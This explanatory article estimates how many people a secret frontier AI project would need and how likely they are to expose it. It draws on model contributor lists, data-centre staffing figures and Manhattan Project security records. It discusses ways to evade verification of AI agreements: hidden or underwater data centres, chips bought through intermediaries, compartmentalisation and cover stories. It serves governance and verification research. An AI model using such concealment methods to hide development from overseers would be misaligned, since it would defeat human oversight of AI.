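# How many people a secret frontier AI project needs, and how likely they are to expose it

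## What a secret AI project has to hide, and from whom

A secret frontier AI project is an effort to train an AI model at or near the best existing capability while keeping at least some outsiders from learning about it. A government, a company, or a government working through companies could run one. Whether such a project could stay secret matters for international agreements on AI, which lose much of their value if one party can break them undetected, and for how far a country can trust its estimates of a rival's progress. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) names a covert state programme like the Manhattan Project as one of three kinds of actor that might break a ban on AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the size of this risk as an open question.

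Satellite images, records of chip sales, and the people involved can all expose a secret AI project. An analyst can estimate the risk that those people will expose it from how many there are, what they know, and how often people in similar positions have talked.

### What training a frontier model takes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides AI development into stages. Staff and contractors first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it (its "weights") to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. It needs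 less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour, which artificially generated data is reducing.

The chips need a building, electricity and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and a site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the length of frontier language models' training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It estimated that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods.

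These figures suggest that a project that built its own gigawatt site and then trained for nine months would have to stay hidden for almost three years, not counting time spent planning or using the finished model. Taking over an existing data centre or renting chips would shorten this a lot, but renting would also involve the owner's staff.

The money also leaves traces, because it has to pass through somebody's accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that figure covers everything the company does and so overstates the cost of a single model.

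All this requires researchers, engineers to keep the chips running, construction crews, suppliers, finance staff and the officials or executives in charge. Each is an *insider*, meaning anyone, including a contractor or supplier, whose work gives them information about the project that outsiders lack. A *knowing insider* understands what the project is for, but many insiders will see only part of it or hear a cover story.

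### Existence, purpose and method

Keeping the project secret can mean hiding that it exists, what it is for, or how it works. A very large data centre is hard to hide, so its owner may leave it in plain view and conceal only that it is used to train a frontier model. A company may also announce that it is training such a model and keep only the code, data, training techniques and weights secret.

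The US government builds some of these distinctions into its rules. Its "special access programs" protect sensitive military work with controls beyond ordinary classification, and the Federation of American Scientists describes three grades of them. Officials may admit that an "acknowledged" program exists, but its contents stay protected. The existence of an "unacknowledged" program is classified. A "waived" program is even more sensitive, and the government may tell only eight senior members of the congressional defence committees about it.

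*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding information from them, and deep when they have no idea that there is anything to ask about. It places secrets on a scale between the two, depending on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

The kinds of people who know a secret can matter as much as the number. Pozen's example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. While only intelligence officers know, their shared training and outlook protect the secret. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers would make exposure more likely, because their job is to enforce the law and they may take their objections to other officials. A safety researcher or an outside auditor might have the same effect on an AI project.

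Pozen also points out that the depth of a secret depends on how broadly one describes it. The public knows that AI companies train new models, so the fact that a company is working on its next model is not a deep secret, but the existence of a particular model with a particular ability may be. Developers often use their newest systems internally before release, and the *International AI Safety Report* finds that the public and policymakers know especially little about systems at that stage. An analyst therefore has to specify which fact the project is hiding before asking whether the project can hide it.

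Pozen argues that once outsiders learn that something is going on, many of them can pool what they know and narrow down the possibilities, so exposing a project's existence also puts the secret of its purpose at risk. The method is harder to guess this way. A reporter could prove that a project exists and what it is for without learning anything that would help a rival copy it, while a spy could copy the method without revealing anything to the public.

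### The public, a rival and the project's own government

Secrets also differ by audience. The three audiences that matter most here are the public, a rival state's intelligence service, and the project's own government, including any legislature or regulator that is supposed to oversee it. Pozen notes that a state secret is usually deep for some people and shallow for others at the same time.

Some audiences can know much more about a secret project than others. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government trains a frontier model at a site labelled as a weather service, and local people believe the sign. A clerk at the firm that supplies the cooling equipment sells delivery records to a rival state, whose analysts notice that the site has more cooling than any weather service needs. After another year of work, they conclude that the site is training a frontier model. They tell only their own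 leaders, because they would lose the clerk as a source if they published. Meanwhile, the country's parliament has approved the money under a general heading without asking questions. The rival now knows that the project exists and what it is for, though not how it works, while the public and most of the parliament know only that the building exists.

The project stayed secret from the public, but from the rival for about a year. *Exposure* is therefore the point at which a named audience learns of the project and believes it is real. The definition includes belief because a rumour without documents can circulate for a long time while officials deny it. The date also matters, because a secret that the public learns five years after the model has done its work may have lasted as long as its keepers needed.

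A company can also hide a project from its own government. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says developers hold models back because they want time for safety testing and have little reason to sell rivals a tool that speeds up their own research. Most of this is ordinary commercial confidentiality, but a company with a far more capable model than officials suspect is also keeping a secret from its government.

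### How information gets out

A *leak* is the deliberate or careless passing of protected information to someone not meant to have it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly for any unauthorised access, public or not, which would include a hacker stealing files without inside help. Such theft is a real danger to a secret project, but the number of insiders is a poor predictor of it, so the narrower meaning suits an estimate based on people.

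In *whistleblowing*, an insider reveals information to report what they believe is wrongdoing or danger. The report need not reach the public, and it need not be a leak, since an inspector may be entitled to hear it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, external recipients as the process went on. The sample came from public lists of notable cases, so it probably misses most people who complained to a manager and then dropped the matter.

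The legal line between a protected report and a punishable leak is also unclear. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). It is uncertain how far existing US law would protect whistleblowers in such a project, partly because they might have to show a "substantial and specific danger" when experts disagree about the risk.

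A *defector* leaves for another state or a rival and takes knowledge with them. *Espionage* is the secret passing or theft of information for a foreign state or a rival. A spy inside the project usually stays in the job. *Careless disclosure* is unintentional, such as when an engineer says too much at a conference or a contractor describes the site in a job application.

Who learns a secret first tends to depend on how it gets out. Spies and defectors inform a rival, which may keep quiet. Whistleblowers go to a manager, a regulator or the press. A careless remark reaches whoever is listening. A search of newspaper archives will therefore find many of the whistleblowers but few of the spies. A project with no public leaks on record may still have had a spy in it from the start.

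### Three views of whether such a project could last

Many writers on AI agreements think a frontier project needs too many people to stay hidden. Baker and colleagues say large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people, and their proposals for checking compliance through personnel depend on it being hard for large groups to collude without anyone talking. In Pozen's account of secrecy, more insiders means more people who might talk, on purpose or by accident, and more messages among them for outsiders to pick up. Insiders who each know a fragment can also put their fragments together.

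*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that people inside a secret AI project may fear what they are building, which may give them another motive to expose it. Hiding the project better can also mean involving more people. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer who puts a data centre under water to hide it from satellites, and who may then have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work. Rivals also know where to look for the researchers, because the relevant population is small. Scher thinks it is plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands.

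The opposing view is that states have hidden very large projects for years. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how the Manhattan Project built the town of Los Alamos in 1943, kept it off public maps, and gave its scientists cover stories. On this view, a project can have many insiders as long as few of them know the secret. *Compartmentalisation* makes this possible by giving each person only the information their task requires. It is still official practice at the Department of Defense, whose *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) limits access to the minimum number of people necessary and splits programs into compartments and sub-compartments.

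AI research may even be easier to hide than weapons work. Scher observes that only its chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace, and cites Barnett's analysis of the technical innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. A secret team could therefore look for new ideas with few chips, but it would still need a large data centre, and people to run it, for the final training run and for ideas that researchers can judge only at large scale.

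Automation may remove most of the people who could reveal the project. *Automated AI research* means AI research and engineering done partly or wholly by AI systems instead of people. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect, and notes that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. This is a strong argument because researchers understand both the purpose and the method, so replacing them would remove the insiders who know what they are working on. Baker and colleagues accept that automation could weaken checks that rely on personnel, but they expect that some leaders, data-centre builders and maintenance staff, and people who oversee the AI systems could remain.

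The three views are compatible. The first is mostly about the number of insiders and the second about how many of them understand what they see, while the third is a forecast that both numbers will fall. People disagree about how large each effect is, and an estimate has to account for each one separately.

### The steps of an estimate

The estimate has five steps. Before starting, the analyst fixes which secret is at stake, from which audience, and for how many years.

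1. Count the insiders, from researchers to suppliers, and note how long each group is involved.
2. Sort them by what they know. A bricklayer and a chief scientist do not carry the same risk, and a simple headcount treats them as if they did.
3. Choose a *leak rate*, written *p*: the chance that one insider causes exposure in one year. With the number of insiders and the number of years, it gives a probability of exposure.
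4. Test the result against secret programmes of the past. If the chosen rate implies that a programme which in fact stayed hidden for a decade should have come out within months, the rate is too high, or too few of its insiders knew enough to matter.
5. Adjust for present conditions. Staff at today's AI companies did not join a wartime weapons laboratory, and their habits of secrecy may differ. Automated research could also change the headcount from the first step while the project is still running.

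## How many people a frontier AI project needs

AI companies do not publish staff lists for whole projects, so the estimate starts with a headcount pieced together from different records. Technical reports name researchers and engineers, while stock-market filings and news reports give company totals. Builders, site staff and suppliers appear in fewer public records, so the numbers for them below are assumptions.

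### Researchers and engineers

Many developers list contributors at the end of a model's technical report. Baker and colleagues counted the names for three prominent models. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4 and 287 people in all. Meta listed 222 and 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 712 and 1,254 for Gemini.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has worked with a smaller group than Meta or Google. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 270 people under research and engineering and another 48 under business and compliance. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), about a different model, lists more than 100 people in its reference for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) lists at least 88 contributors to Google's family of smaller, openly released models.

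Baker and colleagues point out that developers define "contributor" differently. Gemini's list is more than four times as long as GPT-4's, but some of that difference may be because Gemini's developer credited people more freely. The lists also don't distinguish an engineer who spent two weeks repairing a data pipeline from one who spent two years on the training code.

The lists also leave out some people. OpenAI's report thanks Microsoft Azure, the cloud service that supplied the chips, for designing and managing the infrastructure, and Baker and colleagues infer that Azure's staff are not among the 287. They think such lists probably also omit the people who build and maintain data centres, the staff of supplier companies, and some of the developer's own employees, such as product teams. *DeepSeek-V4* thanks one tester by name and an unstated number of others, none of whom count as authors.

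*A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from South Korea, has one of the few contributor lists sorted by job. It names 18 people who worked on the model, 20 on data, two on computing infrastructure and three on business and compliance. Preparing the data therefore took at least as many people as designing and training the model. The list probably leaves out the site's technicians, since two people are unlikely to have run all the computing equipment alone.

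A project also accumulates insiders as people come and go. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 contributors to the previous model in the series, released seven months earlier, and marks ten of them as having since changed affiliation. Comparing the two models' reports shows that 35 people worked on both models and 68 worked on at least one. The later list has only 43 names, so counting only the second team would miss 25 people who know how the first model was made. DeepSeek's list also marks ten researchers and engineers who had already left.

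### The smallest team that could do it

The shortest complete lists, including those for the two A.X models, have about 40 to 60 names. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 52 people, 12 of whom worked at universities, for a model from the South Korean company Upstage. These teams show that a few dozen people can train a large language model. They are weaker evidence about the frontier, because it is unclear how close any of these models came to the best systems of the time.

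The leading companies were small in early 2023. Anthropic began the year with 85 employees, according to The Information, and released the first version of Claude in March. OpenAI had 375 employees in February, a month before it released GPT-4. Anthropic's 85 included managers and office staff, so fewer than 85 people must have trained a model at least close to the frontier.

It is hard to tell whether a team of that size could do the same today. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and already knew how to train large models. Post-training has become more elaborate, and a newcomer would have to catch up with years of unpublished methods. But a new team can now start from openly released models and code, and can hand some of its programming to AI systems. A hundred researchers and engineers is a reasonable lower estimate for a secret project whose members have done this work before. A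 less experienced team would probably need more people or more time.

A secret project's staff have to come from the small pool of frontier researchers, which Scher estimates at thousands or tens of thousands. A team of 300 would be 1% of a pool of 30,000 but 10% of a pool of 3,000. In the smaller pool, former colleagues and recruiters would have a good chance of noticing that so many people had changed jobs and stopped discussing their work. A company that already employs these researchers can avoid this by moving them between internal teams.

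### Why company totals are too high

The leading companies are much larger than these teams. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites these figures from the company's registration filing for its stock-market listing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) gives the same figures and dates the filing to 26 October.

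The figures for OpenAI are less certain. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relays a *Financial Times* report, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. Epoch AI warns that staff counts for both companies appear only sporadically and may already be months old when published.

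A secret project that sells nothing would not need most of these employees. According to Tetley, OpenAI's new hires would work mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay for each use of its models. Serving these customers takes salespeople, support staff, contract lawyers, and engineers to keep the service running day and night, and a secret project could do without nearly all of them.

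The 287 people on the GPT-4 list equal about three-quarters of OpenAI's staff in February 2023, when the company had only just begun selling to the public on a large scale. By contrast, even a team as large as the whole Gemini list would be less than a quarter of Anthropic's current staff.

If the secret project sits inside a larger company, other employees share offices, budgets and chips with its staff. A researcher might have to postpone an experiment, for example, because thousands of chips have gone to a team that nobody will describe. An analyst should count employees who can see enough to become suspicious, even if they never worked on the project. A separate site and payroll would reduce their number, but would require more new buildings, guards and administrators.

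### Builders and site staff

The number of builders depends mainly on whether the project constructs a new data centre. Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about different violations of an AI agreement. If a developer secretly misuses a data centre that inspectors know about, the list includes researchers, officials, the staff who oversee the chips, and anyone who helps deceive the inspectors. If the data centre is secret, they add construction workers, maintenance and security staff, the people who design and set up the computing cluster, supplier staff, and finance, procurement and legal staff.

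*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, a gigawatt would power about 770,000 of them, and newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

The estimates below assume that a site for 100,000 chips employs 1,000 construction workers at its peak and that a gigawatt site employs 4,000. These are round, illustrative figures, and payroll records or building permits for a real site would be better sources. More people work on a site in total than at its peak, because the crews who dig the foundations leave before the electricians and pipefitters arrive, and individual workers move to other jobs. If the total is twice the peak, 2,000 people will have worked on the smaller site and 8,000 on the larger one.

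Operating the finished site takes far fewer people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed around the clock takes slightly more than four people on 40-hour weeks, or about five once holidays and illness are included. If a 130-megawatt site needs 30 such posts for guards, electricians, cooling technicians and people who replace faulty equipment, it employs about 150 people. A gigawatt site with 100 posts employs about 500. The numbers of posts are again assumptions, which an analyst can replace with figures from a real staffing plan.

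A developer that rents its computing power leaves most of this work to another company's employees. Anthropic pays cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, and also rents data-centre capacity, as Daily Sabah reports. Baker and colleagues put Amazon Web Services at around 100,000 employees, but the count should include only the staff at the relevant sites and those who manage the customer's account, because the others would learn nothing about the project.

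What the operators learn depends on their instruments. Baker and colleagues note that broad measurements such as power draw may be enough to distinguish developing a model from customers' everyday use of it. A technician with access to the power meters might work out that a large training run is under way without seeing any code. A guard at the gate mainly sees who arrives and how often.

Hiding a data centre, on land or under water, can increase the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues expect one built underground or disguised as another kind of facility to cost more and involve more accomplices than an ordinary one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the sea floor a possible but much harder place to hide 100,000 chips. It finds that the most effective ways to detect such a site are to watch the few makers of suitable pressure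 vessels and to track the broadcast positions of ships that lay power cables.

Splitting the training run between several smaller sites also requires more people. Each site draws less attention but needs its own guards and technicians at all hours. Ten sites with eight round-the-clock posts each would employ about 400 people, compared with 150 at a single site of the same total capacity.

### Suppliers

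Suppliers are most likely to notice an order when few customers buy on that scale and the buyer has no obvious reason to. Chips are the clearest case. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024, so an order for 100,000 would have been 5% to 7% of that year's shipments. A sales team would remember an order that large and would probably ask who was going to use the chips.

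Buying through intermediaries would make the order less conspicuous. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them. They could probably trace many of the others too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which the paper treats as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips would be more than enough for a frontier project, but only if one buyer could collect them, and each reseller or shipping agent who helped would become another insider.

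A state could also try to make its own chips, but its headcount would then have to include people at the chip factory. An expert who had worked in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to a chip's design, because the change has to pass several approvals and physical tests. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, has about 100,000 employees. Most of them would know nothing about a particular order, but even a small fraction of them could outnumber the research team.

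Makers of memory and networking equipment are less likely to notice the project. They sell much of their output to companies that assemble chips and servers, so a larger order from a familiar customer may hide the project's share. They would learn more if the project bought from them directly, particularly if their engineers had to visit the site to connect tens of thousands of chips to each other.

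To size their equipment, cooling suppliers have to know how much heat the building will produce, and power suppliers have to know how many megawatts to deliver. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. A request for 130 megawatts is therefore hard to mistake for one from an office or a warehouse, though a factory might need as much.

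The project could generate its own power. The same paper points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could perhaps power a hidden data centre without the public grid. It would need a reactor and a trained crew, but military personnel who already hold security clearances may be easier to control than the staff of a private electricity company.

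Many contractors supply training data, but their orders attract little attention. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek brought in subject experts to help define good training data. The company also encouraged outside partners to use its latest model in their routine work and send back records of its performance, which it turned into practice tasks for the next round of training. Those partners had to know that the model existed. Someone who writes difficult mathematics questions for a data company learns much less, because many AI developers buy the same service and the data company need not name its customer.

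Some suppliers work under a rival government. Harris and Harris (2025) report in *America's Superintelligence Project* that American data centres depend on China for key components and that most AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan. Moving this production to the United States would take years. Until then, an American project would have to place orders abroad, where a rival's intelligence service may find it easier to question the people who handle the orders.

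Whether a large chip order raises suspicion depends largely on who places it. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and names eight companies with which it has large contracts, including Microsoft, Amazon and Broadcom. If a company of this size ordered another 100,000 chips, its suppliers would have little reason to wonder why. The same order from a weather service or an unknown firm would raise questions at once. A government that wants to avoid those questions has a strong reason to use an established company, although that brings the company's managers and purchasing staff into the project.

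### A lean, a middle and a large project

The table at the end of this section combines these figures for three hypothetical projects. It counts everyone who takes part, including people who leave before their project ends.

In the lean project, an experienced team of 100 researchers and engineers takes over an existing data centre with 100,000 chips, so it needs no builders and little new equipment. It prepares for nine months and trains for nine, for a total of 18 months. The middle project has 300 researchers and engineers, about as many as DeepSeek-V4 or GPT-4 had. It builds a new site of the same size in 15 months and then trains for nine, for a total of 24 months. The large project has 1,200 researchers and engineers, close to the number on the full Gemini list. It builds a gigawatt site in 24 months and then trains for nine, for a total of 33 months.

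The number of finance, procurement and legal staff follows the ratio in *DeepSeek-V4*, about one for every six researchers and engineers. The lean project needs one supplier with 20 people handling its order, the middle project needs ten such suppliers, and the large project needs 25 with 40 people each. The figures for leaders, cluster staff and data contractors are order-of-magnitude guesses. The number of data contractors is the least certain, because a project could rely almost entirely on existing and artificial data or pay thousands of people to write new examples.

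The totals are 370, 3,280 and 16,200 people for the small, middle and large projects. Builders make up about half or more of the middle and large totals, so an error in the assumed number of builders would change those totals substantially. If the large site needed twice as many builders, its total would rise to 24,200, but the number of people who work with the model would stay the same.

A project could draw many of these people from ordinary commercial work without telling them its purpose. Construction crews build data centres for many customers and rarely need to know what the chips will do. Guards, electricians, cooling technicians, most supplier staff and the contractors who write training examples can also do their jobs while believing a cover story. Some finance staff need only an invoice and a budget code, though the people who negotiate the largest contracts would probably have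 to know more. By compartmentalising the work, the project can also keep its purpose from some engineers, such as those who maintain general-purpose software.

The leaders, most of the researchers and the people who run the computing cluster are much harder to borrow. There are 130 of them in the lean project, 380 in the middle one and 1,500 in the large one. The large project has about 44 times as many people as the lean one, but less than 12 times as many in this group. They make up 35% of the lean project but only 9% of the large one, so comparing total headcounts exaggerates how much more exposed the large project is to people who understand it.

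The table shows how many months each person works on the project. After they leave, they still know what they learned there, so an electrician who spent six months at the site in the first year can still describe it in the third.

| Role | Lean | Middle | Large | Months involved, per person | What they can see |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Leaders and officials | 10 | 30 | 100 | 18 to 33 | Purpose, budget and results |
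| Researchers and engineers | 100 | 300 | 1,200 | 12 to 24 | Some or all of the code, data and model |
| Computing cluster designers and operators | 20 | 50 | 200 | 12 to 18 | Number of chips, how heavily they are working, and probably that a training run is under way |
| Site maintenance and security staff | 150 | 150 | 500 | 9 to 18 | The building, its power and cooling, and who comes and goes |
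| Construction workers | 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 3 to 12 | Location, layout, and the capacity of the power and cooling systems |
| Supplier staff | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 1 to 6 | Their own order, the buyer's name and sometimes the site |
| Training-data contractors | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 1 to 6 | The tasks they write or check, and sometimes an early version of the model |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | 20 | 50 | 200 | 12 to 33 | Payments, contracts and the names of suppliers |
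| **Total** | **370** | **3,280** | **16,200** | | |

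## How much each person knows: compartments and the Manhattan Project

About half of the people in the large project above are construction workers. If one of them talks, the listener learns that somebody is building a data centre, which people living nearby probably already know. A researcher who talks can reveal what the model is for and how capable it is, and may have documents to prove it.

An analyst can allow for this difference by sorting insiders into three groups. The first is the knowing insiders. The second is people who see a telling part of the project, such as the size of a chip order, which would help an informed outsider work out the rest. The third is everyone else, who see nothing unusual. Compartmentalisation keeps people out of the first group, and a cover story can keep them out of the second by giving them an ordinary explanation for what they see.

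The Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, did both on a huge scale. It also left good records. Leslie Groves, the Army general who ran it, commissioned a classified history in late 1944, and all 36 volumes are now public, some with redactions, in the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*.

### Half a million workers

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), uses the project's personnel records to count its workers. Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. AI Frontiers gives a peak of nearly 129,000, including military personnel.

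Both numbers leave out everyone who had already quit or lost their job. Among construction workers, turnover averaged 20% a month at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and 17% at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. The project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them came before the bombings of August 1945, which is nearly four times the peak workforce. Some people may have been hired twice, so the number of individuals could be lower. The estimates above for AI data centres assume that the total number of builders who work on a site is only twice the number there at its busiest, which would be too low if turnover were anything like this.

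The same records show at most a couple of thousand employees at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. *What Was the Manhattan Project?* (Phelan, 2015) quotes a 1945 *Life* magazine estimate that "perhaps only a thousand" people knew the work involved atoms, and that no more than a few dozen understood the whole project. A thousand people would be 0.2% of the wartime workforce.

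*Life*'s estimate is probably too low. By mid-1944 the War Department had briefed seven leaders of Congress, who alone would make up a good part of "a few dozen". In 1943 the government had also asked every newspaper editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy or uranium, which gave many more than a thousand people reason to suspect that the military was interested in atoms. But even if five thousand workers knew what the project was for, they would be only about 1% of the total.

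### How the Army divided the work

The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes two basic rules for sharing classified information. People could receive it only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much of it as their jobs required. Employees worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work.

The Army applied the same principle outside the laboratories. It split up factory blueprints so that each person saw as little as possible of the whole plant. It required suppliers to make the parts of some equipment in one place and assemble them in another. Plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several firms, so that no firm could guess the purpose from what it sold. A secret AI project could divide its chip orders the same way, although each extra supplier would add insiders.

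Most workers did not know what their factory produced. At one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants, officials gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Other workers got no explanation. The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* recounts that when Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be working on, the interviewer told him only that it was secret. President Truman said in his announcement of the bomb that the workers saw great quantities of material going into the plants and nothing coming out (Teaching American History, *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*).

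These workers could tell that the government was hiding something, which made the secret shallow for them in Pozen's sense. Security officers could not explain why silence mattered, so they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. Such appeals were easier to make in wartime than they would be now.

Groves applied the rules to Congress as well. The project drew its money from the Army's general budget until its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, which was too much to pass unnoticed. In February and June 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues briefed three leaders of the House and four senators, who then helped get the money approved without telling most other members. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, had heard rumours of waste. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, he agreed not to object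 on the House floor only after Stimson promised to let him visit some of the project's sites. He and four other congressmen toured Oak Ridge in May 1945.

### Leaks and newspaper stories

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), drawing on the official history, reports over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people (*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*). Most seem to have been careless talk. Security officers usually reprimanded project employees who leaked information and warned them not to do it again.

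The history also lists about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) describes the espionage cases as confirmed and the others as acts of sabotage, but the passage FAS quotes calls both suspected. The National Counterintelligence Center found no wartime sabotage that investigators had definitely traced to enemy agents.

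Some of the 1,500 cases were false alarms that did not begin with an insider. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons that compared the energy in uranium-235 with the greater power of God. Investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The count also leaves out every leak that nobody noticed, so any leak rate calculated from it has to allow for both problems.

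A few newspaper stories came close to revealing something important. In late 1943, a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that the Senate was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and the news agencies picked the story up. Around the same time, Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's military draft mentioning secret work near Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary system for keeping military secrets out of the press, got both stories withdrawn before they spread widely.

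Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, ranks a March 1944 article in the *Cleveland Press* as the worst. In it, John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico, described a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos with five or six thousand residents. He named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director and reported rumours of huge explosions and a theory that Oppenheimer was building a beam to stop the engines of German aircraft. Groves stopped other publications from following up the story, and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he found out that Raper was in his sixties.

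Raper did not need an insider who knew the secret. The head of security at Los Alamos thought that Raper had combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. Thousands of construction workers from the area had worked at the site, and its residents shopped in Santa Fe. The gossip included the precautions, and Raper had heard that mechanics had to pass each piece of work on to someone else half-made. Wellerstein points out that this precaution hinted at how important the project was.

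### The Soviet spies

Counterintelligence officers caught some Soviet spies early. By February 1943 they knew that employees of the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley were passing information to local Communists, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some into posts where it could watch them. In April 1944 the FBI discovered a Soviet agent who had been collecting technical information from staff at the project's Chicago laboratory.

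The Army usually handled such cases quietly. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who spied for Soviet military intelligence while working at the Chicago laboratory. The project removed him without publicity, so a wartime newspaper archive would contain no trace of him. Several years passed before he admitted to the FBI that he had met his Soviet contact.

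The New York Times says the government had a "blind spot" for Soviet espionage. The Berkeley and Chicago cases show that security officers knew about the threat from early 1943. Even so, they missed the spies at Los Alamos, where the most valuable information was.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came to Los Alamos with a British team. He worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives, and gave the Soviet Union much of what he learned. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery of bomb information to June 1945, but the Los Alamos National Laboratory says he had begun spying earlier, in Britain. After the war, American codebreakers decrypted Soviet messages in an operation called VENONA, which led investigators to Fuchs, and the British arrested him in early 1950.

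The physicist Theodore Hall was 19 when he offered his services to the Soviet Union. His information on the bomb confirmed and added to what Fuchs had supplied, according to a history from the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). A second source was useful to Soviet scientists, who had to consider whether the Americans were feeding them false designs. The FBI learned about Hall in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing. The government dropped the case because it did not want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages.

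David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, passed on information about the bomb through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and supplied a physical sample of part of its trigger. According to the Nuclear Museum, the FBI reached him in 1950 through a chain of confessions in which Fuchs identified his courier, Harry Gold, from a photograph, and Gold then implicated Greenglass.

George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence officer, worked in radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Dayton, Ohio. The job gave him a reason to move between buildings, and he reported on the production of plutonium and of polonium, which was needed for the bomb's trigger. American investigators only began to understand what he had done in the 1950s, after he had left for the Soviet Union. The public first heard of him in 2007, when Russia gave him a posthumous award. In September 2019, historians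 confirmed another spy, Oscar Seborer, who had worked at Los Alamos, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fourth atomic spy*.

Compartments could not have kept Fuchs from learning about implosion, because he worked on it. Greenglass, a machinist, understood much less, but he could describe the parts he made, and people in Moscow could combine his description with what the physicists had told them. Koval's job required him to move between compartments. Safety officers, auditors and computer administrators may need to do the same in an AI project.

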